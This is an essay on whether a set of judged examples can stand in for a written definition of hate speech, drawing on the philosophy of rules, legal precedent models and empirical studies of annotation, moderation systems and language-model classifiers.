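The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to show that the same examples can fit conflicting rules. A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colours for emeralds first examined later. Similarly, a rule to remove slurs until the end of June and compliments from July onwards fits every sensible verdict a forum has given by the end of June.

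Goodman answered that we rely on "green" because people have long used it to make predictions, while nobody has used "grue" that way. A learner therefore brings a community's habits to the examples. Someone from a community with different habits could reasonably draw different predictions from the same verdicts.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke finds a similar problem about meaning. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every past answer fits both meanings. The person may reply that adding means counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

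Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding that no fact about a person settles whether they mean addition by "plus". On this reading, we say they mean addition when their answers agree with everyone else's. Other scholars dispute the reading, and it offers little help with hate speech because established users of the term often disagree.

### Rules need something similar

The sceptic's argument applies to written rules too. A moderator who has to remove posts that show contempt may ask what contempt is. A second rule could define it as treating people as inferior, but the moderator can then ask what counts as that. Every further definition contains words that someone has to apply, so at some point the moderator must apply a word without consulting another definition. People usually learn to do that from examples.

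Lewis Carroll described a related regress in 1895. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, first asking Achilles to add a premise that the conclusion follows from them, and then another that it follows from the enlarged set. A moderator could likewise accept the rule against contempt, agree that a post is contemptuous, and still ask for another rule requiring the removal of a post when contempt is prohibited and the post is contemptuous.

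Learning from examples therefore cannot always depend on consulting a rule, because people could not use rules at all if applying each rule required another rule. But this regress is not a reason to prefer examples to rules, since examples also need a learner who is disposed to continue them in the expected way. Nor is it specific to hate speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that if such considerations show that principles can't fully capture moral skill, they show the same wherever people reason or apply concepts. The problem also arises for "grandmother" and "licensed driver", yet written definitions of those terms work well.

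### The argument that there must be a pattern

Even if learners don't consult a rule, they may pick up a pattern that somebody else could state as a rule. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be such a pattern. They are arguing against moral particularists, who deny that right and wrong depend on general principles.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with how factual information changes moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. When we learn that breaking it saved a life, we decide it was right, but we change our minds again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

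The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument, which is easy to adapt to hate speech. If two posts are alike in every factual respect, including the author, audience and setting, either both are hate speech or neither is. Some true statement therefore links facts to verdicts, although it might be an endless list of possible posts with a verdict for each. People learn the concept from a limited number of posts and then apply it correctly to new ones, so they can't have memorised an endless list. The posts that are hate speech must therefore have something in common that learners can pick up.

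The argument depends mostly on the claim about learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that the endless list is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow cases to share one of several features rather than a single common one. Games might be like this, and so might hateful posts, if each contains at least one of a slur used as an insult, a comparison to vermin or a call for exclusion. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, distinguishes such a list from a trivial one that names every individual case. A list of features can cover posts that nobody has written yet.

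They also argue that without a pattern our verdicts would be arbitrary. We expect people who treat two cases differently to point to a factual difference between them. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural, for instance, has to explain why they don't also oppose glasses. Users make the same demand when moderators remove their post but leave a similar one up.

### Replies from particularists

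Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts that people learn moral concepts from instances but denies that the instances must be similar in the way his opponents require. He appeals to Eleanor Rosch's research on prototypes. Learners pick up features typical of birds, such as flying, and count a penguin as a bird because it has enough of them. Tsu adds that people take longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins, which would be odd if they were checking both for the same shared feature.

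The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bird example may not carry over to morality. Even if it does, it doesn't eliminate the pattern. Suppose a moderator removes posts that resemble typical hate speech closely enough. All the removed posts then have something in common, because their resemblance passes the moderator's threshold. Dancy can fairly say that this is not a moral principle, since it doesn't explain why any post is wrong, but it may be enough for a forum that only needs consistent verdicts.

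Jay Garfield raised a different objection, which Tsu endorses. People can learn only what their minds can handle, so any pattern they could pick up would have to be fairly short and clear. Someone should then have been able to state it by now, but nobody has done so convincingly, even for games.

Tsu also draws on McDowell's view that a community's outlook may unite the cases. In one of Tsu's examples, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. Chinese observers would recognise an act of filial piety. A stranger might watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious. The example shows that spotting a pattern in past cases is not enough to understand a concept, though the cases may still have a pattern.

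The claim that people apply the concept correctly also needs more support for hate speech than for games. Annotators often disagree about which posts are hateful, and there is no independent way to tell which of them learned the concept properly. Each annotator may follow a different pattern, or apply a mixture of habits that don't fit together. Tsu mentions that moral judgments in general may be like this. The argument therefore supports, at most, a shared pattern among people who reliably agree about new cases.

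### A pattern nobody can state

Even if that pattern exists, it doesn't follow that people can state it in words a moderator could use, or that they can state it without evaluative words such as "degrading".

A pattern can be learnable without being short or clear. Suppose a trained neural network with 100 million parameters predicts a community's verdicts on new posts very accurately. It follows an exact pattern, since fixed arithmetic turns each text into a verdict. Someone could print out all the parameters, but reading them at 250 a minute would take about nine months without a break, and the reader would be no better at judging the next post. Garfield's objection was about people, whose minds have tighter limits, so the network doesn't refute it. But people can also follow a pattern without being able to state it, as most English speakers do with the order of adjectives.

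A pattern learned by a large network may still be expressible as a short rule. A network with the same number of parameters could learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, and that rule fits in a sentence. To show that hate speech has no such rule, researchers would have to search for one and keep failing, and even then a better writer might find one.

The printed parameters contain no evaluative words, but no moderator could use them. Moderators can use the rule "Remove posts that degrade people", but they must decide what is degrading. Someone who says that hate speech cannot be defined may mean only that no definition is both usable and free of evaluation. That claim is more modest than the claim that the verdicts follow no pattern, and the argument from learning doesn't refute it.

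Analysing the meaning of "hate speech" does not establish that a factual definition is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims about evaluative concepts. The first is that the concept's meaning does not include a factual description that picks out its cases, although someone who studied the cases might still discover one. The second is that no such description exists, and settling this takes more than analysing the concept. If a network matched a community's verdicts using only the text of posts, that would be good evidence against the second claim. Its mistakes would also matter, because they might be concentrated in posts that only people with the community's outlook can judge.

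### Whether lawyers can reason from cases alone

Lawyers have a version of this dispute about analogy, the practice of deciding a case by comparing it with earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that it is unclear why similarity between two situations is a reason to treat them alike. Some theorists deny that legal analogy is a form of reasoning.

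Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend that view in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008). A judge who compares two cases must decide which similarities matter. If a general rule settles this, the judge is really applying the rule, and otherwise the judge is reporting an intuition. On their account, an earlier decision can bind a later judge only through a rule that the earlier court laid down.

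A moderator may see this point when a user asks why a post is like one the forum removed last week. The moderator might answer that both mock the way refugees speak. If the user points out that both posts also rhyme, the moderator has to explain why the mockery matters and the rhyme doesn't, and any explanation is likely to sound like a rule.

In *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), Cass Sunstein largely accepts that reasoning by analogy needs a governing idea, but he thinks judges find it by comparing the cases and often couldn't have stated it beforehand. They can also agree on a modest principle without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, two moderators might agree to remove mockery of refugees' accents even though one cares about dignity and the other about keeping users. Alexander and Sherwin can reply that a rule found by comparing cases is still a rule. But if Sunstein is right,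 a forum that gave its moderators rules without cases would make it harder for them to discover new rules.

Grant Lamond goes further in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) and argues that they don't. He treats a precedent as a decision that certain reasons justified an outcome, given everything else about the case. Later judges must accept that the decision was correct, but they may distinguish a new case, which means deciding it differently because its facts differ in a relevant way.

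A judge who wants to avoid a precedent can usually find some difference between the two cases. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, described two limits on this. A later court may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrower rule must still produce the same result in the earlier case. If a forum removed an outsider's quotation under a rule against contempt, its moderators could later add an exception for authors who belong to the group. They could not add one for quotations, because that exception would have protected the original post.

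### Horty's model of precedent

The philosopher John Horty has turned Lamond's idea into a formal model. Each feature of a case counts towards one outcome, and a precedent records the features, the outcome and the decision-maker's reason. The reason must outweigh all the features on the losing side. A later decision is permissible if it doesn't contradict the rankings earlier decisions established.

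Suppose the forum's only precedent is a post that showed contempt for a group inside a quotation. Contempt counts towards removing a post and quotation towards keeping it. The moderator removed the post because of the contempt, which established this ranking:

{quotation} < {contempt}

The next post has the same features and also calls for the group's exclusion. To keep it, a moderator would have to say that the quotation outweighs the contempt and the call for exclusion together. But then the quotation would also outweigh the contempt alone, which contradicts the precedent, so the moderator must remove the post.

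Another post shows contempt inside a quotation, but its author belongs to the group, which counts towards keeping it. The precedent doesn't settle whether the author's membership outweighs the contempt, so a moderator may decide either way but can't keep the post merely because it is a quotation.

| Features of the new post | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|
| Contempt, quotation | Remove |
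| Contempt, quotation, call for exclusion | Remove |
| Contempt, quotation, author in the group | Nothing |
| Call for exclusion, quotation | Nothing |

The precedent acts as a partial rule that requires moderators to remove any post that shows contempt, unless a feature other than quotation favours keeping it. Of the 16 combinations of the four features, nine include features both for and against removal. The precedent settles two of these and leaves seven open. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, identifies simple tests for whether a precedent forces a decision, based on its relevant differences from the new case. Here a moderator need only check that the new post shows contempt and has no feature in favour of keeping it that the old post lacked.

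The recorded reason can matter as much as the verdict. Suppose the moderator keeps the post by the member of the group and gives the author's membership as the reason. The forum must then also keep a post in which a member shows contempt in their own words, unless something else counts towards removing it. If the moderator had given both membership and quotation as the reason, the forum could still decide that later post either way. A collection of posts labelled only "keep" or "remove" leaves out these reasons.

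Horty also proves that his model permits the same decisions as Raz and Simpson's two limits on narrowing a rule. Within the model, lawyers who see a precedent as a rule open to narrowing will therefore allow the same verdicts as lawyers who see it as a ranking of reasons. Whether a precedent is really a rule then matters much less in practice, although Alexander and Sherwin would object that a rule later judges can narrow is too weak to guide anyone.

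Their objection becomes stronger if moderators can also reinterpret old reasons. Suppose the original post had also contained a slur, but the moderator had cited only the contempt. Moderators would then have to remove a later quotation that showed contempt without a slur. But if they could reinterpret the old reason as contempt combined with a slur, the precedent would no longer decide the later case. After enough reinterpretation, the precedent would bind only in cases at least as bad as the original.

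### Where the features come from

Horty's model doesn't solve the problem of choosing among the 65,536 rules, because most of the narrowing happens before anyone judges a post. Somebody has already listed the features and decided which outcome each one favours, which leaves only the 168 rules in which an extra reason for removal never causes a post to be kept and an extra reason for keeping it never causes it to be removed. The precedent then halves the number to 84.

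The list can also contain the evaluations that a definition was meant to avoid. If the list includes contempt, a moderator has to judge whether a post shows it before applying the model. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version with several levels, in which basic features support intermediate ones, and these bear on the final decision. Precedents could then help settle what counts as contempt, but someone would still have to supply the basic features.

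Particularists would object to fixing the side that each feature favours. In Dancy's view, the same consideration can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. The fact that a joke is funny is usually a reason to tell it, but at a solemn moment it may be a reason not to. A forum's moderators might think that quotation makes contempt less serious but makes a call for exclusion worse, because quoting a manifesto helps to spread it. None of the 168 rules allows this. The moderators could replace "quotation" with two more specific features, one for quoting an insult and one for quoting a manifesto, but they would need to notice the problem first. When a post first uses an AI-generated copy of someone's voice, they will also have to decide whether that belongs on the list and which side it favours, and they can't infer either from the forum's earlier verdicts.

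## Where judged examples and trained models carry definitions of their own

In Horty's model of precedent, someone lists the relevant features before anyone judges a post. A collection of labelled posts has no such list, but other choices can similarly change later verdicts without appearing in a written rule. Someone decides which posts to collect, designs the annotation form, and combines the annotators' answers into one label. A developer then picks a model that already associates some kinds of language with hate. Researchers have measured many of the effects of these choices.

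### Which posts get collected

Abusive posts are too rare for random sampling to find many. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that at most 3 percent of tweets are abusive. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy's 2016 dataset contains about 5,700 abusive tweets, and finding that many at random would mean labelling at least 190,000 tweets. Waseem and Hovy instead searched for words likely to occur near abuse. Their results included many tweets about whether women should be football commentators.

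The words most strongly associated with abuse in the Waseem dataset were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, sampled almost at random, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Waseem tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It classified 70 percent of them as abusive, although at most 5 percent were. The search used to collect the Waseem tweets had found mostly abusive tweets about football, so the classifier had few harmless ones to learn from. It could therefore make this error even if none of the people who labelled the tweets believed that football is abusive.

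One account had written 99 percent of the racist tweets in the same dataset, so a classifier could score well by recognising that account's style and usual subjects.

These are older results from a classifier that had almost no information beyond its training data. A current language model has been trained on enough text about football to avoid the same mistake. But the selection of test examples still affects how well a model appears to work. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, and on average 0.7 percent were hateful. They then measured the average precision of existing models, which is high when a model ranks hateful texts above the rest. It was 87.2 percent on the artificial sentences of HateCheck, 40 percent on older academic datasets and only 9.4 percent on the random tweets.

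Much of that gap arises because hateful texts are rare. Ranking texts at random would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts, so 9.4 percent is about 13 times better than guessing. The academic datasets also emphasised different targets from the ones people attacked most in practice. In the German sample, 66 percent of hateful tweets were about politics, such as one calling the Greens vermin. Many written definitions don't protect political groups, so part of this mismatch comes from Tonneau and colleagues' broad definition.

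A deployed filter can also follow a different criterion from the one its owner publishes. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which filters chat on the streaming site Twitch, by sending over 107,000 comments to channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments, and on some datasets it missed up to 94 percent. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, it blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5 percent of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, which Twitch's guidelines allow.

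AutoMod therefore behaves much like the small forum's first rule against slurs, although Twitch's written policy is about hatred and prejudice. Outsiders don't know how Twitch trained AutoMod, so the audit doesn't show whether the choice of training posts caused this mismatch.

### What the labelling form adds

Instructions for annotators usually include a few sample items, which annotators may take as a guide to the whole task. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks for language understanding, most of them collections of questions that paid workers wrote. On average, about 73 percent of the sample items in the instructions shared one pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 60 percent of the items workers then wrote. In one benchmark, roughly a third of the sample questions began with wording like "What is the name", and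 so did more than half of the workers' questions.

The workers might have written such questions anyway. To check, Parmar and colleagues took two of the benchmarks and compared questions that workers wrote after seeing samples with questions written without them. The pattern was much rarer without samples, so the samples probably caused a good part of it. This is only indirect evidence about hate speech, because annotators usually label posts that somebody else wrote. Still, if every sample in a set of guidelines contains a slur, annotators could reasonably conclude that their task is to find slurs.

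The layout of a labeling form can change the labels even when the definitions and samples stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a form and had them label the same 3,000 tweets, collecting about 9,000 labels per version. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Annotators who saw both options on one screen marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech. Those who went through their whole batch for hate speech before going back for offensive language marked 33.5 percent.

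Annotators who saw both options may have been content to tick only the milder one. Whatever the reason, a researcher who published the definition and the labels but not the form would omit something that affected the results. The order of the tweets seems to matter too. A follow-up analysis in Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) found that annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as hateful or offensive if it came late in their batch.

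Kern and colleagues also trained a small model on the labels from each version of the form. When the models classified new tweets for hate speech, agreement between pairs of them was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.84. Each version had different annotators, so some of the remaining disagreement would have occurred even with the same layout. The form therefore appears to shift the boundary of hate speech somewhat without changing the basic concept.

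### What a majority vote removes

Suppose three annotators agree on how severe every post is, on a scale from 0 to 10, but one calls a post hateful from 3 upwards, another from 5 and the third from 8. A majority vote labels every post from 5 upwards as hateful. The middle annotator's threshold has become the definition, although nobody chose it for that purpose, and the published labels don't show the other two thresholds. If different people label each post, as they often do in crowdsourced projects, the threshold also changes from post to post.

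Something like this may have happened in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the annotators had disagreed about 48.7 percent of the training posts. For 42.6 percent of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. The paper concentrates on this boundary, but for the other 57 percent, at least one annotator had called the post normal. A majority vote therefore often hides a disagreement about whether there was anything wrong with the post.

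HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that justified their labels. When two people split over whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words marked by either person were marked by both in 58 percent of pairs. Most had evidently read the same passage and judged it differently, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation for many of the splits. With only three annotators per post and no information about who they were, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from culture or from individual habit.

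A small model trained on the majority labels was right about 80 percent of unanimous test posts and 58 percent of disputed ones. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the majority among three people is nearly random when opinion is evenly divided. But training on majority labels also made the model more confident about posts that had divided people. When it was wrong about a post that had split annotators between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a model that learned from each annotator separately. The second model was also somewhat less accurate on disputed posts.

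Keeping groups of like-minded annotators separate can work better than merging everyone's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares the two approaches on hate speech in 13 languages, and separate groups scored higher in nine. In English the score rose from 47.4 to 69.5 out of 100, but in Hausa it fell from 48.2 to 35.9. Someone still has to decide how to form the groups and what to do when they disagree about a post, so this approach postpones the choice of a threshold.

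### Which resemblances count

Even a perfect set of labels doesn't determine how a learner will use them. The earlier calculation with the similarity formula compared a new post, which contained a slur but had no hostile aim, with two remembered posts. The forum had removed one for a slur with a hostile aim and kept the other, which had neither. The table starts with the original weights and shows what happens when only the weights change.

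| Weight on slur | Weight on hostile aim | Similarity to removed post | Similarity to kept post | Chance of removal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Swapping the weights reduces the chance of removal to 0.23, even though the examples and verdicts are the same. Two moderators could both honestly say they were only following precedent, while the one using the first set of weights acts roughly as if the rule were "remove slurs" and the one using the last set acts roughly as if it were "remove hostility".

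More examples, especially ones with only one of the two features, would narrow the range of weights that fit. But real posts have far more than two features, and a system that looks up similar posts needs a way to compare them from the start.

### How CaseLaw's examples carry a policy

The CaseLaw system at Xiaohongshu classifies new posts by a vote among 40,000 judged ones, without using a written policy. Lu and colleagues say it keeps the policy separate from the models, since staff can change the policy by relabelling cases. But several parts of the system besides the labels also affect its verdicts.

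Before any comparison, a model called NoteCap turns each post into a structured description. It quotes passages from the post, typically six to eight, and adds the main claim, the topic, a narrower topic and the type of expression, such as a complaint. NoteCap chooses the passages that seem most relevant to a possible violation, so it must already treat some kinds of wording as riskier than others.

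Lu and colleagues measured how much the description of a post matters, using 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. They kept the same embedding model and changed only the descriptions. When the system compared the original text of posts, 66.0 percent of the posts it called safe were safe. The figure rose to 73.0 percent with ordinary summaries and 85.6 percent with NoteCap's descriptions. A large share of the performance that people might otherwise credit to the precedents came from choosing what to record about each post.

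Each stored case also has its own threshold for how similar a new post must be before the case can vote. The researchers set these thresholds using posts already labelled as safe or violating under the current policy, balancing missed violations against false alarms. A number therefore determines how widely each case applies, a question lawyers argue about in words when they deal with precedents.

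The mix of cases in the library also matters. With equal numbers of cases for each of the four risk levels, the system found 76.6 percent of the posts at the level it handled worst. That share fell to 51.4 percent with a library of the same size in which the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Someone could therefore make the platform stricter or more lenient by adding correctly labelled cases of one kind.

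Twenty moderators labelled the posts using written descriptions of each risk level, and reviewers checked a tenth of their work in every round. The experiment changed the policy by adding four written exemptions, including one for factual discussion of an individual that doesn't generalise to a whole gender and one for sadness about a lost relationship. Posts that met an exemption received a lower risk level.

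CaseLaw applied the new policy almost as well as the old one. Its precision, averaged over the four levels, fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 percent, even though it never received the exemptions as text. This is good evidence that judged examples can convey a written policy to a system that cannot take the policy itself as input. It is much weaker evidence that examples can replace a written policy, because people needed the written exemptions to decide which labels to change.

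### The notion a model already has

A language model has some implicit definition of hate speech before a developer gives it a policy or examples. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested how hard that definition is to change. Without supplying a policy, they asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets. The tweets came from a collection by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, which Kern's experiment also used. Its original annotators had labelled each tweet hate speech, offensive or neither. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) found that, of the datasets it compared, this collection had the heaviest and broadest use of slurs and profanity, because of how its creators had searched for tweets.

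Barreto and colleagues then wrote two policies. The permissive one removes only tweets that explicitly dehumanise people because of a protected characteristic, and it allows slurs not intended to dehumanise. The restrictive one removes anything that could be considered disrespectful to any person or group, and ends "When in doubt, remove." They applied the permissive policy to tweets a model had initially removed and the restrictive policy to tweets it had allowed, and counted how many verdicts changed. They also fine-tuned each model on 1,500 labelled tweets per policy and counted the changes again.

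| Model and policy | Tweets tested | Changed by the written policy | Changed after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, permissive | 373 | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama, restrictive | 127 | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral, permissive | 414 | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, restrictive | 86 | 58.1% | 11.6% |

By Barreto and colleagues' measure, the written policies changed between 48 and 73 percent of the conflicting verdicts, and fine-tuning on labelled examples helped in one case and hurt in three. They conclude that earlier training can limit the effect of both kinds of instruction. But their measure counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, and many of those verdicts were right. For instance, the permissive policy still bans dehumanising tweets, so a model that kept removing them was following the policy.

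The labels used for fine-tuning allow a fairer count. Under both policies, hate speech is labeled for removal and tweets in the "neither" class are labeled as allowed, while the label for offensive tweets depends on the policy. Among the tweets that the permissive labels would allow, the written policy changed about 69 percent of Llama's verdicts and 84 percent of Mistral's. Both models still removed some tweets they had been told to allow, but fewer than the table suggests.

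In the restrictive-policy test, 99 of the 127 tweets that Llama had initially allowed belonged to the "neither" class, so a model following the labels would still allow them. Llama removed 37 of those 99 with the written policy but only 5 after fine-tuning. Across all 127 tweets, its decisions matched the labels on 86 with the written policy and 116 after fine-tuning. By this measure, the fine-tuning that seems to have hurt Llama most had taught it the labels very well. Mistral's low figure probably has a similar explanation, since 72 of its 86 tweets were in the "neither" class.

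The experiment therefore shows a hidden definition, but not the one it was meant to find. The written policy bans anything disrespectful to anyone, while the labels mark only what Davidson's annotators considered hateful or offensive. Llama may have been right to remove some of those 37 tweets under the written policy. A platform that used the labels to teach its strict policy would have taught the annotators' older and milder standard instead.

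The results on health claims are clearer evidence that a model's verdicts can persist despite a contrary policy. Barreto and colleagues told the models to remove any health claim without clear mainstream medical support. Llama then removed only 17 percent of the false claims it had first allowed, while Mistral removed 83 percent. The policy and the labels both required removal, but Llama may have lacked the knowledge needed to identify the claims as false, which no definition of misinformation can supply. The published materials also give a single opening prompt for both tasks. It calls the text a "health claim", which may have distorted the models' first verdicts on the tweets.

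A small model's notion of hate speech may be too unstable to count as a definition. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, asked models whether texts were hate speech without defining the term. They began each prompt by assigning the model one of the 16 personality types from a popular questionnaire. For one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, changing a single personality trait reversed the verdict on 63 percent of about 20,000 tweets. A developer who leaves out the definition may therefore get an idea of hate speech that depends on the rest of the prompt.

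### Giving models a definition of reclaimed slurs

A developer can try to correct how a model identifies hate speech by giving it a definition. Chance and Chang tried this with reclaimed slurs in their 2026 audit. They compared the verdicts of eight systems on the 300 posts from the *IYKYK* study with the majority view of annotators from the affected groups. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The annotators had barely agreed with each other about reclamation, so no system could be expected to match them closely. But on the n-word, nearly every system's kappa was below zero.

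Two of the eight systems had criteria that a prompt could not change. The other six were tested with a basic prompt and with one that added guidance. For most of them, the guidance defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It raised four systems' F1 scores for recognising reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27, and lowered the scores of Llama 3 and WildChat.

The definitions strongly affected models' reasons. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became prominent in their explanations. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Models had previously given different kinds of reasons for different slurs, such as affection for the b-word, but much of that variety disappeared. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision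 more than how they make it.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to test, because vocabulary and verdicts have no common scale. An improvement of 0.27 in F1 is fairly large. But the longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, which makes models more likely to read a term as reclaimed regardless of the definitions. The audit doesn't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the definitions.

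ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved its score without becoming much better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory language. When the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's average estimate of the likelihood that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so becoming more lenient raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

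For the same reason, users should be cautious about the explanations they receive. A model that repeats the platform's definition may seem to have applied it, even when it would have reached the same verdict without a definition.

The models in these three studies date from around 2024, and newer ones may follow definitions better. When Majumdar and colleagues tested 2026 models on Bluesky posts, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged, so written policies do affect their verdicts. But when Lu and colleagues gave a recent Qwen 3.5 model Xiaohongshu's policy without any judged posts, it correctly identified only 41 to 55 percent of the posts at each risk level. Neither study separately examined cases where the policy conflicted with what the model would have decided without it.

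### Correcting a criterion that nobody wrote

These findings support the critics who say that a set of judged examples contains a definition. A defender of examples can accept this and still argue that an unwritten criterion may serve a platform better than a written one, as long as people can find and correct its mistakes. Written rules also leave criteria unstated, in words such as "degrade". Rewording a rule can change thousands of verdicts in ways its author didn't foresee, while relabelling one case mostly affects similar posts.

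Some hidden criteria are easy to find. Wiegand and colleagues discovered the football problem by listing the words most associated with abuse. They suggest diluting it by adding random tweets that contain those words. They also suggest limiting the number of posts from any one author. *Web(er) of Hate* recommends that researchers document the perspectives and assumptions behind their datasets, which would help others look for hidden criteria.

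CaseLaw makes correction easier than fine-tuning does. A moderator who doubts a verdict can look at the stored posts counted as votes for it. Each post has a written rationale, although this doesn't count in the vote. When the policy changes, staff search for affected cases by keyword and similarity, relabel them and keep a record of the changes.

Correcting cases can still be laborious. If 12 stored posts count towards restricting a new post and four count towards allowing it, a moderator would have to relabel five of the 12 to reverse the result. Errors can also survive the checks, because Xiaohongshu accepts a batch of new cases when reviewers agree with at least 95 percent of a sample. A library of 40,000 could therefore contain about 2,000 labels that a reviewer would dispute. Using several posts to decide each result limits the damage from any one wrong label, but not from a mistake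 that moderators make repeatedly.

Relabelling has a more serious limit, which is that it can't separate cases with the same description. Suppose the platform decides to treat a joke about men differently when a man tells it, but NoteCap's descriptions record nothing about the author. If a man and a woman posted the same joke, the system would retrieve the same precedents for both and give both the same verdict, however carefully the moderators had labelled the stored cases. To separate them, the platform would have to add the author's gender to the descriptions, and someone would first have to recognise that it mattered and say so.

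## Turning judgments into written rules and using the two together

If a set of judged examples contains a definition, someone should be able to write it down, give it to a person or model that hasn't seen the examples, and get the same verdicts. Researchers have tried to automate this for a related kind of judgment, people's choices between two answers from a chatbot. Developers use large collections of these choices to train and rank language models, but the collections record only which answer someone preferred, not why.

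### Extracting principles from verdicts

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start with such choices and search for a short list of principles that reproduces them. They call the list a constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a model uses them to judge answers.

The search begins by giving a language model one pair of answers and the person's choice. The model proposes several principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output", and repeats this for other pairs. Many proposals are nearly identical, so a program groups those with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random. The model then tests each remaining principle on every pair, marking whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply. Findeis and colleagues drop principles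 that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or get more choices wrong than right. They rank the rest by the number of choices each gets right minus the number it gets wrong, and the top few become the constitution. To test the constitution, they include it in a model's prompt, have the model judge pairs, and count how many of the original choices it reproduces.

This ranking favours broad principles over accurate ones. Among 100 pairs, a principle that gets 50 right and 30 wrong scores 20, while one that applies to only 12 and gets them all right scores 12. The method would drop an exception that applied to only 8 pairs, even if it was never wrong. Moderators who used the method on their own verdicts could easily lose an exception for reclaimed slurs.

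Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the verdicts, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers reversed every verdict. GPT-4o then matched 27 percent of them without a constitution and 66 percent with one, so the principles clearly conveyed something about the verdicts. But GPT-4o would have matched about 73 percent by following a one-line rule to choose the opposite of its usual answer. A short rule may therefore exist for verdicts that a search like this leaves unexplained.

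Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried the method on three collections of choices with six models. Constitutions of 30 principles reproduced 64.5 percent of new choices on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then improved the search by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting borderline ones using cases where they had worked or failed, but this raised the average only to 65.5 percent.

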